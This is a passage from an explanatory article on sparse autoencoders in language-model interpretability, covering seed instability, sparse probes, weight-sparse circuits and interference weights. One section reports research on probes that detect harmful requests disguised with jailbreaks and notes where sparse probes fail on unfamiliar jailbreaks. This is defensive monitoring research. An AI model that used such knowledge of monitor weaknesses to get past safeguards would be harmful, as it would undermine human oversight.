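The lasso has a milder version of this problem. Too heavy a penalty drops some variables and shifts the coefficients of the others, but the variables keep their meanings, whereas in an autoencoder those meanings change. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out that methods which give correlated variables similar coefficients do so only when the correlation is very high, while in an autoencoder even small correlations cause mixing.

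Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the best number of active latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at around 200, judging by how much the latents' directions overlap and by performance on more than 100 classification tasks. Many public autoencoders use fewer than 100. In the first-letter experiments, however, the cleanest latents came from autoencoders with roughly 25 to 100 active latents, and the best number varied from letter to letter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a single setting can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

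A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latents are right, in the same way that good predictions are weak evidence for individual coefficients. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on synthetic data, autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. On real language models, autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values matched fully trained ones in interpretability. A latent that looks meaningful is less impressive if a partly random procedure produces equally good ones, just as a gene set that predicts cancer survival is less impressive when random gene sets predict it too.

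### The same data with a different seed

Training begins from random numbers, which a setting called the seed determines. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and kept the data and even their order the same. They then paired each latent in one autoencoder with a partner in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoders or decoders, and if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both comparisons. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

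Two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M with different seeds, each with about 32,000 latents, shared 42% of them. For the much larger Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with about 131,000 latents each shared 30%. When nine autoencoders were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the most similar latent under another seed was unrelated to them.

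The variables the lasso selects vary with the data, but a sparse autoencoder can learn different latents even from the same data. Its objective has many local optima, and the random seed determines which one training reaches. Paulo and Belrose found that latents matched more closely across seeds when training was longer, and less closely when the autoencoder had more latents. Autoencoders with a lasso-type penalty were also more stable across seeds than the popular kind that fixes the number of active latents.

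Agreement between sparse autoencoders can also mislead. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, so any similarity between the latents of two of them may be partly due to the shared seed.

How much the disagreement matters depends on which latents are affected. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Those that do not recur have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of spelling or wording. As a group, however, they reflect structure that does recur. If several features lie in one plane, every autoencoder may find the plane, but each can describe it with a different pair of directions. Similarly, for the two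 variables correlated at 0.99, the data fixed the sum of the coefficients but not how it was divided between them.

### Where the comparison with regression stops

The regression examples had a right answer, even if it could not be found from the data, because a gene either affects metastasis or does not. It isn't clear that a language model has one correct list of features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's latents are a useful way of dividing up the model's activity, but should not be taken as a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. On that view, two different lists need not contradict each other, just as two maps can divide the same country into different regions.

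Researchers who study language models also have two advantages over doctors and economists. They can record all of the model's activity on as much text as they like, so no variable goes unrecorded as intensive care did in the pneumonia records. And they can intervene in the model. Chanin and colleagues could switch off latent 1085 and observe the effect, whereas doctors could not send pneumonia patients home at random.

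Even so, if a latent's direction mixes several features, switching it off shows the effect of the whole mixture. The effect also depends on the layer. From about layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the model has already copied the information about the first letter to the position where it will answer, so switching off latents at the original word has little effect, even though the word still starts with S.

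### Sparse probes

The latents of a trained autoencoder can serve as input variables in an ordinary regression, which again raises the problem of selecting among correlated variables. A probe is a linear classifier that predicts from a model's activity whether some concept is present, such as a request for something harmful. A dense probe uses all the numbers in the activity, while a sparse probe uses a few latents. A sparse probe has less room to pick up accidental correlations, so one would hope that it does better in unfamiliar situations.

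In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 data sets with Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. For each data set, they ranked the latents by how much their average activation differed between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. They compared the results with five standard methods applied directly to the model's activity.

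To make the comparison fair, the team imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With plenty of training data, this practitioner would choose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, which would slightly lower average performance on new data. The result was similar when data were scarce or classes were unbalanced. Validation data are a poor guide when labels are wrong or the kind of text shifts, so in those cases the team compared sparse probes directly with logistic regression. The sparse probes were again no better on average.

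A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the same texts, its AUC fell to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. The latent does not respond to the French phrase at all. The concept and the English words always occurred together in the English data, so it was impossible to tell from that data which of the two the latent stood for.

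Other latents were proxies. One distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that data set, AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and human texts were more likely to end in a space.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reached a similar result on a single task that matters more for safety. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), and tested them on new data with different jailbreaks. Dense probes were almost perfect even on the new data. Probes using a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents could, and they also worked on new examples of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training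 the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the dense probes.

A dense probe also did worse when it was given only the autoencoder's reconstruction, so part of the problem is that the autoencoder loses relevant information, which choosing better latents could not fix. Smith and colleagues also mention the possibility that the model has no single concept of harmful intent and that the dense probe combines many concepts. A short list of latents would then fail even if every latent on it were correct.

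The comparison was slightly unfair to the sparse probes because the team had used them to find and remove accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which the dense probes might otherwise have relied on. But Smith and colleagues think they could have found these differences by other means, and they decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how, by late 2025, the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to work that it can test on concrete tasks.

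### Discovery and better designs

Supporters of sparse autoencoders reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. *Position* (2025) accepts that autoencoders may be inferior when researchers already know which concept to look for, but argues that they are powerful tools for finding concepts nobody had thought of. For example, an auditor might use one to find an unsuspected influence on a model's decisions.

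The probing studies give this some support. The full stops are one discovery of this kind. Another is a latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences and often didn't match the labels in a well-known data set. Many of those labels turned out to be wrong, and this one latent classified the mislabelled sentences considerably better than logistic regression on the full activity. Kantamneni and colleagues note, however, that ordinary methods could have uncovered both problems.

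A latent also need not be as reliable when it is used for discovery. If it leads researchers to a hypothesis they can test separately, it hardly matters that the latent misses some cases or that training with another seed would have produced a different one. But researchers cannot conclude that a concept is absent from the model just because no latent represents it.

Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by arranging their latents in nested groups, for instance the first 128, the first 512 and so on up to 32,768. Each group has to reconstruct the activity without the latents outside it. If a general latent in the smallest group stayed inactive on "short" because a specific latent outside the group covered it, the smallest group would reconstruct "short" badly. But the small groups are narrow autoencoders, so hedging affects them more.

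Absorption makes a general latent respond too little when the specific feature is present, while hedging makes it respond too much. To balance these errors, Chanin and colleagues adjusted how much each group of latents counts in training in *Feature Hedging*. In a simulation with one general and three specific features, giving the inner group a weight of 0.25 made the errors nearly cancel. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each group three quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several measures, including sparse probing, over both the standard and the Matryoshka design. One measure got worse, and the team does not expect any single weight to suit every feature. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024, the newer ones seemed slightly better for probing, but the difference was not statistically significant.

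### Circuits that are readable but may not be faithful

Researchers look for circuits, the connections through which some parts of a model affect others, because knowing which features are present does not explain what the model does with them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed every part the model did not need for a simple task, and what remained was often small enough to draw on a whiteboard. When announcing the paper, the OpenAI team called such models extremely expensive to train and thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build a leading model this way.

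*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match what the full model computes. This could happen if two parts of a model both compute the answer to a task and the model adds their results. Removing one part may leave the answer unchanged, so the pruned circuit performs the task with only the other, much as a lasso formula with x₁ alone can predict nearly as well as one with both variables. The circuit then describes the pruned model correctly but leaves out half of how the original model computes the answer.

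*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* examines single weights across all the training text instead of on one task, which avoids the risk of describing only what a weight does in a narrow setting. This does not settle whether a particular pruned circuit is faithful, because a circuit could be incomplete even if every weight in it is easy to interpret.

Tools that replace parts of an ordinary model with sparse units have a related weakness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small logical model with a known mechanism, in which such a tool can turn a multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step calculations. The sum matches the model's behaviour but hides the steps. Researchers may not always need a replacement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that a model's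 own neurons can describe its circuits as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

### Interference weights

In ordinary models, superposition creates connections that serve no purpose. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study a model that must recover its features after passing them through a space with fewer dimensions than features. For example, three features can lie in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the others. But the weight between two features is the cosine of the angle between them, which is −0.5.

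If only the first feature is present, the outputs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The model sets negative outputs to zero, so the result is correct. If the first two features are present, each of their outputs is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the correct value. The arrangement therefore works well as long as the features rarely occur together, and the weights of −0.5 remain as a side effect. Anyone who assumed that non-zero weights represent meaningful connections would conclude that each feature suppresses the other two.

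Olah and colleagues call these interference weights. In a larger simulation with 128 features in 16 dimensions, they overlapped in size with the useful weights. Comparing models trained from different seeds helps distinguish the two in such simulations, because only the useful weights tend to agree across models.

Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found interference weights in a trained single-layer model. When this model reads ACETYLCHOLIN, it correctly predicts a final E. Yet the largest direct weight from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model outweigh it, so it seldom affects the prediction, and when it does, it makes the prediction worse.

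Large weights can also cancel. One feature in the same model responds to line breaks, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which wrongly suggests that it responds to position. Position contributes to the feature by two routes, and these contributions add up to a nearly constant amount. The weight from the line-break token is small and easy to overlook. As with the heartbeat that two sensors share, reading the weights one at a time gives the wrong idea of what the weighted sum responds to.

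A weight's effect on the model's output on real text is a better guide than its size. The model has 2.9 million parameters, which expand to about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, lowering the typical probability of the correct next token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats, lowering that probability by about 10%. But the connections that help the model still outnumber its original parameters, so removing the interference does not leave a short list. Transformer Circuits Thread suggests that a better set of features might shorten it.
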